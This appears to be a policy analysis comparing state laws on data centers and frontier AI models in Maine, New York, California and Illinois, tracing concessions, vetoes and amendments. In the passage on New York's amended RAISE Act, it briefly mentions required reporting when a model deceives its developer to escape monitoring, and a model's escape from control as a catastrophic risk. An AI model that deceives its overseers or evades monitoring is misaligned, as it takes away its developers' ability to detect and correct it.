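On April 29, the House voted 72 to 65 to override the veto, short of the 92 votes it needed. Seven members who had supported the pause on April 6 voted to let the veto stand, according to a comparison of that earlier vote with the Maine House of Representatives' *Roll Call No. 828V* (2026). Six of the seven had also voted for the exemption. Another five former supporters were absent, while the bill gained the votes of one former opponent and one member who had missed the earlier vote.

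The six fit the pattern of members who wanted a pause with an exemption but would not oppose the governor to get one without it. They did not decide the outcome, because even the 82 votes of April 6 would have fallen 14 short of two thirds of the members then voting. Sachs had predicted that the override would fail, according to The Maine Monitor.

The Senate probably never voted on the veto of LD 307, although several news reports say it did, and Kail gives the count as 20 to 11. The Maine County Commissioners Association attributes the 20–11 vote to a different bill, about sealing criminal records, that Mills vetoed on the same day. LegiScan lists no Senate override vote on LD 307 and shows that the House filed the bill as dead after its own vote.

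### What Maine was left with

The veto left Maine with no pause on data centers. At the end of April, McDonald said his company had almost finished cleaning up the mill and was shipping its paper machines to Pakistan. He expected Sentinel to open the data center early in 2028, while Egan gives the end of 2027. The Jay project thus stayed on schedule, and developers elsewhere in Maine could still apply for permits for data centers of any size.

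On the day of the override vote, Mills kept the part of the bill that nobody had seriously contested by signing an executive order to create a 15-member council to study large data centers. Its findings are due in late January 2027. Budion reports that Mills also told the Department of Energy Resources to find ways of protecting electricity customers from the costs. The order did not stop any permits. Sachs had urged the governor to use her own authority to stop state agencies from issuing them, which would have achieved part of the bill's purpose. The legislature may take up the issue again in 2027, by which time Maine will have a new governor.

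### New York's bill and its exemptions

On June 4, 2026, New York's legislature passed the Responsible Data Center Development Act (A11560 in the Assembly, S10642 in the Senate). For one year, it would halt permits for data centers with a peak demand of 20 megawatts or more, the same threshold as in Maine. The law firm Mintz's *New York Legislature Passes First-In-The-Nation Data Center Moratorium, Awaiting Governor's Signature* (2026) describes two exemptions based on a project's history. The first covers projects that start construction by the day the act takes effect, and the second covers renewals and modifications of a developer's existing approvals.

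A third exemption covers data centers that serve "public research", according to Buffalo Toronto Public Media's *Push still on for more extensive data center legislation* (2026). It is a carve-out based on use, unlike the first two exemptions, which are grandfather clauses.

These exemptions apply only to the pause, not to the bill's permanent rules. Mintz notes that existing, newly operating and expanding data centers would all have duties on energy efficiency, labor, community benefits and environmental review. Data centers would also have to get 90 percent of their power from renewable sources by 2040 and pay separate electricity and water rates to cover the cost of new infrastructure. A developer that broke ground in time would avoid the one-year delay but would still have to follow the more expensive rules afterward. The Maine bill had no such permanent rules, so an exemption there would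 have freed a project from the bill entirely.

Hochul did not sign the bill when it passed. On July 14, she signed Executive Order 62, which imposed a pause of up to one year. The order also directed agencies to study the effects of data centers and to explore a fund, paid for by developers, to invest in the grid. King (2026), in *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium*, quotes her as saying "progress shouldn't arrive with a higher utility bill". No other state had a statewide pause in force.

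The order applies only to data centers above 50 megawatts, and its exemptions are broader than the bill's. Agencies can continue with applications they have already determined are complete. They can also issue permits that officials must grant to any applicant who meets fixed requirements. Manufacturing, medical, educational and research facilities are exempt whatever stage they have reached.

The higher threshold and wider exemptions in Hochul's order suggest what she might ask for if she bargains over the bill. They are not strictly concessions, because she was writing her own order and needed nobody's vote. Assemblyman Bill Conrad, who voted for the bill, told Buffalo Toronto Public Media that he expected her to seek amendments. He also wondered why she hadn't simply signed the legislature's version.

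### One project under two cut-offs

A hypothetical developer plans to build a 60-megawatt commercial data center in New York but has not broken ground. The state agency has determined that the developer's permit application is complete, meaning the agency has the documents it needs for its review, but it has not yet decided whether to grant the permit.

The project exceeds the 20-megawatt threshold in the legislature's bill. It does not qualify for the construction exemption, and the developer is seeking a new approval rather than renewing or modifying an old one. If the bill took effect that day, the developer would have to wait a year for its permit.

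The project also exceeds the executive order's threshold of 50 megawatts. But because the application is complete, the agency can keep reviewing it and grant the permit during the pause. The agency may still refuse the permit on ordinary grounds.

Changing one fact at a time shows how far the two texts differ.

| Imagined project | Legislature's bill | Executive Order 62 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 MW commercial center, no application yet | Paused | Not covered |
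| 60 MW commercial center, complete application, no construction | Paused | Exempt |
| 60 MW commercial center, construction begun, one discretionary permit not yet applied for | Exempt | Probably paused for that permit |
| 60 MW center for a hospital, no application yet | Paused | Exempt |

The order is probably stricter in the third of these cases and weaker in the others. A developer that has started building may still need a later permit, and the order's exemption for complete applications does not help if the developer has not applied for that permit. The result would depend on whether officials had any discretion over the permit and whether agencies treated it as part of an earlier application.

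A cut-off based on construction protects a developer that has spent heavily on equipment and concrete, which is expensive to undo. It leaves out one that has paid for land, engineering and a long permit process but is still waiting for approval. A cut-off based on permit status can cover that earlier stage too, so it exempts more projects. Some of them might never have been built, because a developer can apply without having the money or customers to build. The Maine committee's version relied on site control and a utility's confirmation, which a developer might have obtained before applying for any permit, but it added tests of finance and harm to exclude speculative projects.

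The two New York cut-offs also differ in who can affect whether a project qualifies. A developer with its permits in hand can start construction early to beat a deadline. The definition of starting then matters, since clearing part of a site costs far less than pouring foundations. Only the agency can declare an application complete, which makes a last-minute rush harder but gives officials some influence over which projects are exempt.

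### What a late signature changes

New York's bill takes effect when the governor signs it, and its construction exemption is tied to that day, so the longer she waits, the more time developers have to break ground. Conrad said that bills needing this kind of negotiation are usually not signed until December, which would be about six months after the legislature passed this one.

The executive order limits the rush for some projects. Since July, the developer of a data center above 50 megawatts generally cannot get the permits to start building without a complete application. Commercial centers between 20 and 50 megawatts can still get them, as can larger ones that the order exempts. The hypothetical 60-megawatt project could receive its permit in October, break ground in November and be exempt from the bill by the time Hochul signed it in December, although the bill would have paused it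 in June. The legislature could prevent this with a chapter amendment that sets an earlier cut-off.

Hochul had not yet decided on the bill on September 2, according to *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul* (Hughes, 2026). On November 23, *Full list* (Clark, 2026) reported that she had signed 40 of a group of bills and vetoed the other 21. The data center pause is not among the measures the article highlights, so she had probably still not acted on it. If she signs the bill in December, its one-year pause would run until December 2027, several months after her own order must end.

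## California: SB 1047, vetoed after concessions, and SB 53, signed

Maine's legislature refused the one concession its governor had asked for. In California, Senator Scott Wiener made many concessions on SB 1047, his 2024 bill on the most powerful AI models, but Governor Gavin Newsom still vetoed it. A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, Wiener's much lighter bill on the same kind of model.

SB 1047 dealt with "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), would have required developers to have a safety plan and the ability to shut a model down before training it. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing a critical harm.

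### From "or" to "and"

The first large concession changed which models the bill covered. In March 2024, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), the bill covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or any model likely to perform about as well as such a model on common benchmarks. By June, after the Senate had passed the bill 32 to 1, Wiener had limited it to models trained with both more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million worth of computing at market prices.

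The old test would have covered more models as algorithms improved. If a developer had matched a 10^26 model with half the operations, the bill would have covered the new model at 5 × 10^25. The new test would have covered fewer models as computing got cheaper. *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), made this point and cited a rough estimate of $70 million for 10^26 operations in 2024. At that price, a developer could have used about 1.4 × 10^26 operations before reaching $100 million. If the price had halved, the limit would have risen to about 2.9 × 10^26. Starting in 2027, a state agency could have changed the number of operations but not the dollar figure, so it could not have brought the cheaper models back under the bill.

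Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, hoped the change would matter little in practice because the largest developers would soon spend far more than $100 million on a model. The change let Wiener say the bill did not apply to startups or universities. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) used the $100 million figure to make the same point when it defended the bill in June. It still listed three business groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress, as opponents.

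The second concession concerned fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on new data. Under the June text, anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations took on a developer's duties. In August, Wiener added a condition that the fine-tuning had to cost more than $10 million. At the 2024 estimate, 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $21 million, so the new condition would have exempted nobody at first. It would have mattered only if prices fell by more than half or the agency lowered the number of operations. But it permanently guaranteed that people who adapted open models, which anyone can download and modify, would not take on those duties if they spent $10 million or less.

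The amendment may also have created an unintended gap. The final text put the same $10 million minimum into its definition of a "covered model derivative", the term for modified copies that the original developer also had to make safe. Read literally, the definition excluded any copy that someone else had fine-tuned for less than $10 million, although cheap fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards. The original developer would still have had to describe how it tested for the risks of later modifications.

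### The August amendments

Wiener announced the fine-tuning change on August 15 along with several others, some of which Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had requested. Calvin, counsel at one of the advocacy groups behind the bill, describes the changes from its supporters' point of view in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The main changes to oversight and liability were as follows.

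| Subject | Before August | After August |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A new Frontier Model Division | An existing agency, with a nine-member board |
| Developer's declaration to the state | Certification under penalty of perjury | "Statement of compliance", with no new criminal liability |
| Legal standard | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" to prevent unreasonable risk |
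| Civil penalties for developers | Available without any harm | Only after harm or an imminent threat to public safety |

Instead of giving reasonable assurance about how a model would turn out, developers would have had to take reasonable care. They could have met this standard by doing what a sensible person would have done in the same position, even if the model later caused harm. California's civil code already holds people responsible for injuries caused by a lack of ordinary care, as the Senate Judiciary Committee noted in March, so the softened standard was close to one that developers already faced in lawsuits. The bill would still have added to it by letting the state act before anyone was hurt and by telling courts to compare a developer's safety plan with those of its competitors.

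Under the final text of SB 1047, the attorney general could no longer have sought a fine before any harm occurred, but could still have asked a court to order a developer to comply. Crouse (2024), in *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*, overstates the change by reporting that Anthropic persuaded legislators to remove the threat of legal action by the attorney general. After a harmful violation, the fine could have reached 10 percent of the market cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30 percent for later violations. For a newly trained model that only just met the $100 million test, the maximum fines would have been $10 million and $30 million.

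Some amendments made the bill stricter. The final bill required developers to publish their safety plans and audit reports, with redactions, instead of sending them only to the new division. It also required yearly audits from January 2026, whereas the June version had required an outside auditor's certificate from 2028. The earlier date suggests that the amendments were not meant only to appease the industry.

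### Whom the concessions won

Only Anthropic clearly moved toward the bill because of the amendments. On August 21, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but that the company was not certain of this (Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation*). He approved of requiring companies to adopt safety plans and be honest about them, but was still worried about the court orders, the rules for auditors and the short deadline for reporting incidents. Wiener said he had accepted several, but not all, of Anthropic's proposals.

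Elon Musk, whose company xAI also trains large models, publicly backed the bill in late August. He cited his long-standing support for AI regulation as his reason, not any amendment, so he may well have supported the stricter version too.

OpenAI, Google, Meta, the startup investor Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz remained opposed. According to Campus Technology, they feared that the thresholds and liability rules would hold back innovation and burden smaller developers. They also thought the state should regulate specific misuses instead of the models themselves. The AI Alliance, an industry group that promotes open AI, asked how a developer could shut down a model that other people had already downloaded. The final bill largely resolved this problem by limiting the shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled.

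Eight of California's 52 members of Congress also objected. According to Crouse, they argued that it was too early to require tests for which no standards existed. They also thought the bill focused on extreme disasters and neglected problems such as deepfakes, discrimination and lost jobs. To meet objections like these, Wiener would have had to write a different bill rather than raise the threshold or reduce the fine.

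The concessions did not increase the bill's support in the Senate. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, an encyclopedia article, gives the final votes as 48 to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate. The weakened bill had nine opponents in the Senate, up from one for the earlier version. Lobbying grew over the summer, so a stricter bill might have lost more votes. But the bill received seven more votes in the Assembly than the 41 it needed, and these counts don't show that any of the changes was a saving amendment.

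### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe, that developers should have to adopt safety protocols, and that the state might have to act without Congress. But he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous.

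Wiener's concession had made the bill more open to that criticism. The March version would have covered cheaper models that performed as well as one trained with 10^26 operations, but the June amendment removed that provision. The March version probably would not have satisfied Newsom either, because a small model that is good only at designing viruses might do badly on common benchmarks and so fall outside both versions.

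Newsom also objected that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not anyone used the system in a risky setting. This objection, that the bill covered too many uses, seems at odds with his complaint that it covered too few models. The two are consistent if he wanted a law based on how people use AI instead of how much computing went into it. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* (thezvi), Mowshowitz replies that rules about use come too late, because nobody can enforce them on users once a dangerous model exists.

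A third objection was that the rules had to keep pace with the technology. SB 1047 partly addressed this by requiring a state agency to update the number of operations every year. But the agency could not change the $100 million minimum, which also came from the June concession.

### What can be inferred about Newsom's motives

Brice (2024) reports in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* that technology companies lobbied intensely against the bill. Newsom opened his veto message by noting that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California. Both facts are consistent with Newsom wanting to protect an important industry, but neither shows that lobbying decided the veto, because a governor who sincerely thought the bill was badly designed would have faced the same lobbying and could have written the same sentence.

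Newsom's signing of SB 53 a year later is better evidence of his objections to SB 1047, since it shows which features he was willing to accept. SB 53 keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and places its main duties only on large companies, and no agency can change its definitions by regulation. If Newsom's main objection had been that SB 1047 ignored small models and adapted too slowly, he should have objected to SB 53 too.

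Newsom more likely objected to what SB 1047 required of developers than to its threshold. But he could reasonably have rejected a crude threshold in SB 1047 and accepted one in SB 53, because a badly chosen threshold does less harm in a law that only requires companies to disclose what they are doing. He had also received an expert report between the two decisions.

Unlike Governor Mills in Maine, Newsom did not name in his veto message any amendment that would have earned his signature. Wiener had weakened his bill to satisfy companies, and nothing in the message suggests that Newsom would have signed it after another such concession.

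### What SB 53 left out from the start

After the veto, Newsom set up a working group led by the academics and policy experts Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes. Its final report, published in June 2025, emphasized transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Wiener built SB 53 around these ideas, so the main argument for the bill came from a report the governor had commissioned.

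SB 53 never included several of SB 1047's duties. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), written for a July hearing, describes a bill with no ban on releasing dangerous models, no new board and no requirement that developers be able to shut a model down. The committee proposed requiring developers to disclose whether they could do so, but the final law does not include that requirement. SB 1047 would also have required cloud companies to identify customers renting enough computing to train a covered model, but SB 53 places no duties on cloud companies.

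### The audits and other duties dropped on the way

The July version of SB 53 did not require outside audits until the committee added a yearly audit of whether each large developer was following its own safety plan. The committee set the start for 2030, four years later than in SB 1047, to give the small auditing industry time to grow. It passed the bill 10 to 0 with this clause. Legislators then removed the clause before the final votes, and the successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) suggest that they did so in the amendments just before those of September 5. The law now requires large developers only to describe how they use outside evaluators and to report how far those evaluators were involved, so a developer that used none could comply by saying so.

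The September analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, also titled *SB 53* (2025), lists the audits among more than a dozen changes made "to address opposition concerns". Legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. They also removed the attorney general's power to update the definition of a covered developer and excluded contractors from the whistleblower protections. Developers no longer had to publish their assessments of the risks from using models internally, but had to send confidential summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

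The change to incident reporting may matter more than the smaller fine. The July version required developers to report any theft of a frontier model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Under the final text (GovBuddy, *SB 53*, 2025), a theft counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. A foreign government could therefore steal a model and the developer would not have to report it under this clause until someone was hurt, when a warning would be much less useful. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours.

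At least one late change broadened the bill. In July, the definition of a catastrophic risk required more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The final law lowered the threshold for deaths or serious injuries to 50.

### Two tiers of developers

Both of SB 53's tiers start at 10^26 operations, with no minimum training cost, so unlike SB 1047, the law will keep covering models above that threshold as computing gets cheaper. But first-tier developers, those with $500 million or less in revenue, must publish a basic report with each new model that contains little about safety. It lists the model's release date, languages, output types, intended uses and restrictions on use, as well as the developer's website and a way to contact the developer.

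Most of the catastrophic-risk duties apply only to developers in the second tier, which is based on the revenue of a developer and its affiliates in the previous year. These large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and summarize their risk assessments whenever they release a new frontier model. A company with billions of dollars in investment but little revenue would stay in the first tier, however capable its model. New York later adopted much the same structure.

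A large developer mostly decides what its own framework requires. If it promises a strict test and then skips it, it has broken the law, but it can avoid that risk by promising less. The main check is publicity, since a developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue. But the law is stricter in one respect than SB 1047 was after its August amendments. The attorney general can seek a fine even if nobody has been harmed, when a large developer fails to publish a required document, makes a prohibited false statement or ignores its own framework.

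### Votes and supporters

The Senate passed SB 53 by 37 to 0 in May 2025, before the Assembly added the reporting duties, so that vote is weak evidence of support for them. The Assembly passed the amended bill on September 12. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) gives a preliminary count of 45 to 7, while FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lists 59 votes in favor, probably because it includes votes recorded later. The Senate accepted the changes the next day by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and Newsom signed the bill on September 29, exactly a year after his veto.

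The Senate's final vote on SB 53 was almost the same as its 30 to 9 vote on SB 1047, although SB 53 required far less of developers. The Assembly passed SB 1047 with 48 votes and SB 53 with 59. The outcomes differed because the governor vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53.

Anthropic supported SB 53, as did labor unions, the University of California and many AI safety groups. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed it. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet said they would oppose it unless legislators amended it, and the Senate's September 9 list still includes both as opponents. The list came only days after the last amendments, so the positions on it may have been out of date. OpenAI, Google and Meta, which had all written against SB 1047, are not on the list themselves, though companies often leave opposition to their trade associations.

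### The two bills compared

| Duty or power | SB 1047, as passed in 2024 | SB 53, as signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing, plus some expensive fine-tuned models | Over 10^26 operations, including fine-tuning |
| Companies covered | Any developer of a covered model | Any for basic duties; over $500 million in revenue for most others |
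| Updating the threshold | State agency sets the number of operations yearly | Legislature, after yearly advice from a state department |
| Safety plan | Before training, under a duty of reasonable care | Published framework that the developer designs and must follow |
| Shutdown capability | Required | Not required |
| Risk assessment before release | Required, with records that others could use to repeat the tests | Summary of assessments under the developer's own framework |
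| Releasing a model with unreasonable risk | Banned | Not banned |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, including theft of a model | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; usually only after harm |
| Cloud companies | Must identify certain customers | No duties |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on serious safety risks |
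| Maximum fine for a developer | 10 percent of computing cost, then 30 percent, after harm or imminent threat | $1 million per violation, with no harm needed |

### SB 53's first year

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and the first official figures on how it is working are due a year later. The Office of Emergency Services must then report to the legislature on the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must report on whistleblowers. Both reports will combine cases and omit names, so they may show how many incidents the state learned about but not which developers had them.

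In the meantime, outsiders can check compliance with some duties much more easily than with others. Anyone can see whether a large developer has published a framework, or released a model without the required report. But they can't see incidents that a developer fails to report, and the law exempts incident reports from public records requests.

Full compliance with the publication duties would be weak evidence that SB 53 had changed what companies do, because the legislature found that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. The law also lets a developer meet its reporting duty through the "system card" that many companies release with a new model. Better evidence would be a company that started publishing these documents only in 2026 or later, or one that kept a promise it would otherwise have dropped.

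Enforcement also depends on funding. California's Department of Justice told legislators that it could not carry out the law without extra money. It estimated that it would need eight staff and about $2 million a year, which is roughly the total of two maximum fines.

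## New York's RAISE Act: concessions made after the legislature had voted

The New York legislature passed the RAISE Act, sponsored by Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, before Governor Hochul stated her terms. She signed it in December 2025 in return for a chapter amendment that replaced almost the whole text. In California, Wiener had weakened SB 1047 before the final vote without knowing what Newsom would accept.

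### How a chapter amendment works

The procedure usually has four steps.

1. Both chambers pass the bill, often in June, but hold it until the governor asks for it. MultiState (2025), which tracks state legislation, describes this as a longstanding agreement between the two sides. For a controversial bill, the governor can wait until late December.
2. The governor negotiates with the sponsors and legislative leaders. Once the legislature formally delivers the bill, she has ten days, not counting Sundays, to act on it, according to City & State (2025).
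3. If they agree, she signs the bill as passed and issues a memo outlining the changes. The main sponsors commit that both chambers will vote for those changes in the next session, as New York Focus' *How the Governor Upends Bills Before Signing Them* (2024) explains.
4. In the new year, the legislature passes a second bill containing the changes, and the governor signs it. Until then, the original text remains the law.

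The governor's power comes from her veto and its timing. If she vetoes a bill in December, its sponsors must override her or pass it again the following year. MultiState gives the example of a ban on non-compete agreements that lawmakers passed in June 2023; Hochul asked for the bill on December 22 and vetoed it. But she has to defend a veto to the bill's supporters. A chapter amendment lets her approve a bill while changing the parts she dislikes, including its basic intent, according to Reinvent Albany's *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About “Chapter Amendments”* (2023).

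Lawmakers could let the governor sign a bill and then never pass the second bill containing the changes they promised her. No law prevents this, and it would have kept the RAISE Act stricter. But MultiState writes that no legislature has dared to try. The likely reason is that the same people bargain again every December. Hochul had signed 713 bills and vetoed 140 by late December 2025, and MultiState estimates that she has changed about one in seven of the bills sent to her. At that rate, roughly 120 of that year's bills depended on similar promises. If lawmakers broke one promise, she could start vetoing such bills instead, and many other sponsors would lose theirs.

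John Kaehny, head of the reform group Reinvent Albany, told New York Focus that the practice makes the state government less accountable. The legislature's 213 members vote on a text in June, and a much smaller group rewrites it in private in December. Members later vote on the changes, but they can reject them only by breaking a promise their leaders made.

### What the legislature had already removed

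When Bores introduced the RAISE Act, he wrote that AI developers needed to have a safety plan, have a third party review it, not fire employees who flag risks, and disclose major security incidents. The first version of the bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), included all four requirements. Large developers would have had to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they complied with the bill's safety and transparency rules. The bill would also have protected employees, contractors and unpaid advisers who reported serious risks.

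The sponsors amended the bill on June 3 and June 9, 2025, according to Open States, and both chambers passed it on June 12. The version they passed, printed by the New York State Senate in 2025 under the same title, contains neither the audit nor the employee protections. Cooley and Davis Wright Tremaine describe the audit as part of the act that Hochul signed, and Cooley also says her amendment removed the employee protections. But the legislature had dropped both provisions about six months before she signed.

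Bores's office said New York's labor law already covered most, if not all, of what the employee section did, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). If so, removing the section was closer to a correction than a concession. MultiState reports no similar explanation for the change to the audit, and it is unclear whether the bill needed that change to pass.

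The legislature also changed the maximum fines. The first version capped them at 5 percent of what a developer had spent on computing to train its frontier models for a first violation, and 15 percent for later ones. A developer that had spent $1 billion would have risked fines of $50 million and then $150 million. The June version replaced the percentages with fixed limits of $10 million and $30 million, which lowered the maximum for developers that had spent more than $200 million and raised it for those that had spent less.

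### Hochul's offer and the final deal

Hochul opened the negotiations by proposing to replace the bill with California's SB 53 almost word for word, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). She treated this as her best offer, but the sponsors could not accept a bill weakened that much. According to MultiState, she reportedly threatened to veto the bill if she could not replace its text.

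Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on December 19, ten days after the legislature delivered it. In her memo, she complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She also called the agreed changes "clarifications", although they replaced the entire article that the bill had added to state law.

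The sponsors had meanwhile negotiated stricter terms than Hochul had offered. Developers would have to report serious incidents within 72 hours, instead of California's 15 days, once they reasonably believed that one had occurred. A new state office would oversee the law. Safety frameworks would have to describe "in detail" how a developer "handles" each risk, whereas California requires a description of how it "approaches" each one. Fines could reach $3 million for repeat violations, though Hochul had reportedly preferred a flat $1 million.

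According to the memo, Hochul signed on the basis of this agreement. This is good evidence that the bill needed some concession to become law, but it does not show that the bill needed every change in the package. Hochul had already gone beyond what she called her best offer and might have gone further.

The legislature passed the amendments it had promised with little dissent. The Senate approved the bill 58 to 1 on January 28, 2026, and the Assembly passed it on March 11, according to PRIA's *New York S 8828*. Hochul signed it on March 27. The original act was due to take effect on March 19, 90 days after she signed it, so the stricter version seems to have been in force, on paper, for eight days. The amending law moved the effective date to January 1, 2027.

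### The two texts compared

The table compares the version that passed in June 2025 with the amending law, as the New York State Senate (2026) printed it.

| Subject | Passed in June 2025 | Amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing, or distilled from such a model for over $5 million | Over 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning |
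| Developers with full duties | Over $100 million spent on training frontier models | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Deploying a model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Banned | Not banned |
| Safety tests | Records detailed enough for others to repeat them | Published summaries of risk assessments |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, including events that show increased risk | Within 72 hours, usually only after harm; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
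| Oversight | Attorney general and homeland security division receive documents | New office in the Department of Financial Services, with power to make rules |
| Registration | None | Disclosure statement and a fee for large developers |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The largest concession was removing the ban on unsafe deployment. The ban covered both a developer's own use of a model and its release to customers, with exceptions for uses such as training and testing. A developer that found an unreasonable risk of critical harm could not have deployed the model until it reduced the risk. Under the amended law, it can release the model if it publishes a summary of its assessment and follows its own framework, which might or might not forbid the release. The original act also let the attorney general seek a court order requiring a developer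 to comply, whereas the amended article mentions only fines.

The sponsors kept the 72-hour reporting deadline, but it now applies to fewer incidents. Under the June version, developers had to report a model's theft if it clearly increased the risk of critical harm. The amended law adopts California's narrower definition, under which someone must first be hurt, with one exception. If a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and the deception materially increases catastrophic risk, the developer must report it even if nobody has been hurt.

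Some changes broadened the law. The threshold for mass casualties fell from 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50, and a model's escape from its developer's control became a separate category of catastrophic risk. Smaller frontier developers, which had no duties under the June version, must now publish basic reports and disclose incidents.

### Models distilled from larger ones

Distillation trains a small model to imitate a large one. In a common form, a developer gives the large model many prompts, records its answers and trains the small model to produce similar ones. The small model can gain much of the large model's ability with far fewer operations, so a threshold based on training compute may miss it.

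Suppose a developer trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations for $210 million, at the rough 2024 price of $70 million per 10^26. It then distills that model into a smaller one using 10^25 operations, for $7 million. Under the June version, both would have been frontier models, the smaller one because it cost more than $5 million. Under the amended law, only the larger one is, so the developer can release the smaller one without a transparency report.

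But the clause would not have covered everyone who distilled a frontier model. The June version placed duties only on developers that had spent more than $100 million on training frontier models. A startup that had spent only $7 million, all of it on imitating another company's model, would have had no duties. The clause mainly covered smaller models made by companies whose large models were already covered, and New York gave up coverage of those smaller models when it removed the clause.

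### Revenue instead of spending

The sponsors also objected that the revenue test, like California's, misses well-funded companies with little revenue. City & State adds that Chinese developers generally have lower revenue. A test based on spending would have covered more companies in both groups.

For example, a startup might raise $2 billion, spend $280 million training a model with 4 × 10^26 operations, and earn $40 million a year. The June version would have required the startup to have a full safety protocol and barred it from deploying a dangerous model. The amended law requires only the basic report and incident reports, and its fines do not apply to a company of that size.

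The new test also covers some developers that the old one missed. A company with $1 billion in revenue might train its only frontier model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations for $84 million. The June version would not have covered this company because it required more than $100 million in spending, but the new version imposes full duties on it. Cheaper computing will make such cases more common. MultiState concludes that both versions cover the most advanced developers, so the change matters most for well-funded startups and foreign companies.

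### Universities and Empire AI

Both versions have a carve-out for academic research. The original exempted accredited colleges and universities to the extent that they were doing such research. If a university transferred all its rights in a frontier model to a company, the company took on the duties of a large developer, so it could not avoid the law by buying a model that a university had trained.

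The amended law limits the carve-out to institutions in New York and omits the rule on transfers. It defines a frontier developer as whoever trained the model or began training it, so a company that bought a finished model from a university and did not train it further might have no duties. The gap is probably small for now, because few universities can afford a training run of 10^26 operations.

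The amendment also exempts Empire AI, a public-private research consortium. The state budgeted $90 million in capital grants for it in 2025, according to MultiState. Unlike the universities' exemption, this one is not limited to academic research, so the consortium would be exempt even if it trained a frontier model for another purpose.

### What the sponsors gained

Gounardes called the result "the strongest law in the country", and Bores said it proved that California's law was only a first step. These claims are fair if the law is compared with a veto. The largest developers already had to comply with SB 53 in California, so a New York copy of it would have added little. New York mainly added faster incident reports, higher fines for repeat violations and a new office.

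The office may be the most valuable of these, because it can consider further reporting and publication requirements, such as requiring information about what happened after an incident, without waiting for the legislature. It probably cannot use this power to restore the ban on unsafe deployment, because the ban is not a reporting rule.

Large developers must also file a disclosure statement at least every two years, naming their main owners and people whom officials can contact. The office will publish a list of the companies that have filed, to help outsiders see who is covered. Those companies must share the cost of running the office, whereas California's Department of Justice said it needed extra money to enforce SB 53. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees. A full year of daily penalties would total $365,000, less than 0.1 percent of the revenue of any company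 large enough to owe it.

### Illinois brings back the audit

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, the third state law on frontier models and the first to require yearly independent audits. The law requires these audits of frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and it also protects whistleblowers. Its maximum fines match New York's, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

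The requirements for disclosure to the state and whistleblower protection begin on January 1, 2027, and those for the safety framework and audits begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Developers have about 18 months from the signing to prepare for an audit.

Illinois based its law on those of California and New York. This supports Bores's view of a weaker law as a first step, because Illinois lawmakers could add audits to duties that the largest companies already had elsewhere. The audit requirement does not seem to have reduced support for the bill much. Varona (2026) reports in *Illinois Nears Frontier AI Safety Law With Audit Mandate* that the Illinois House passed it unanimously and that Pritzker announced the same day that he would sign it.

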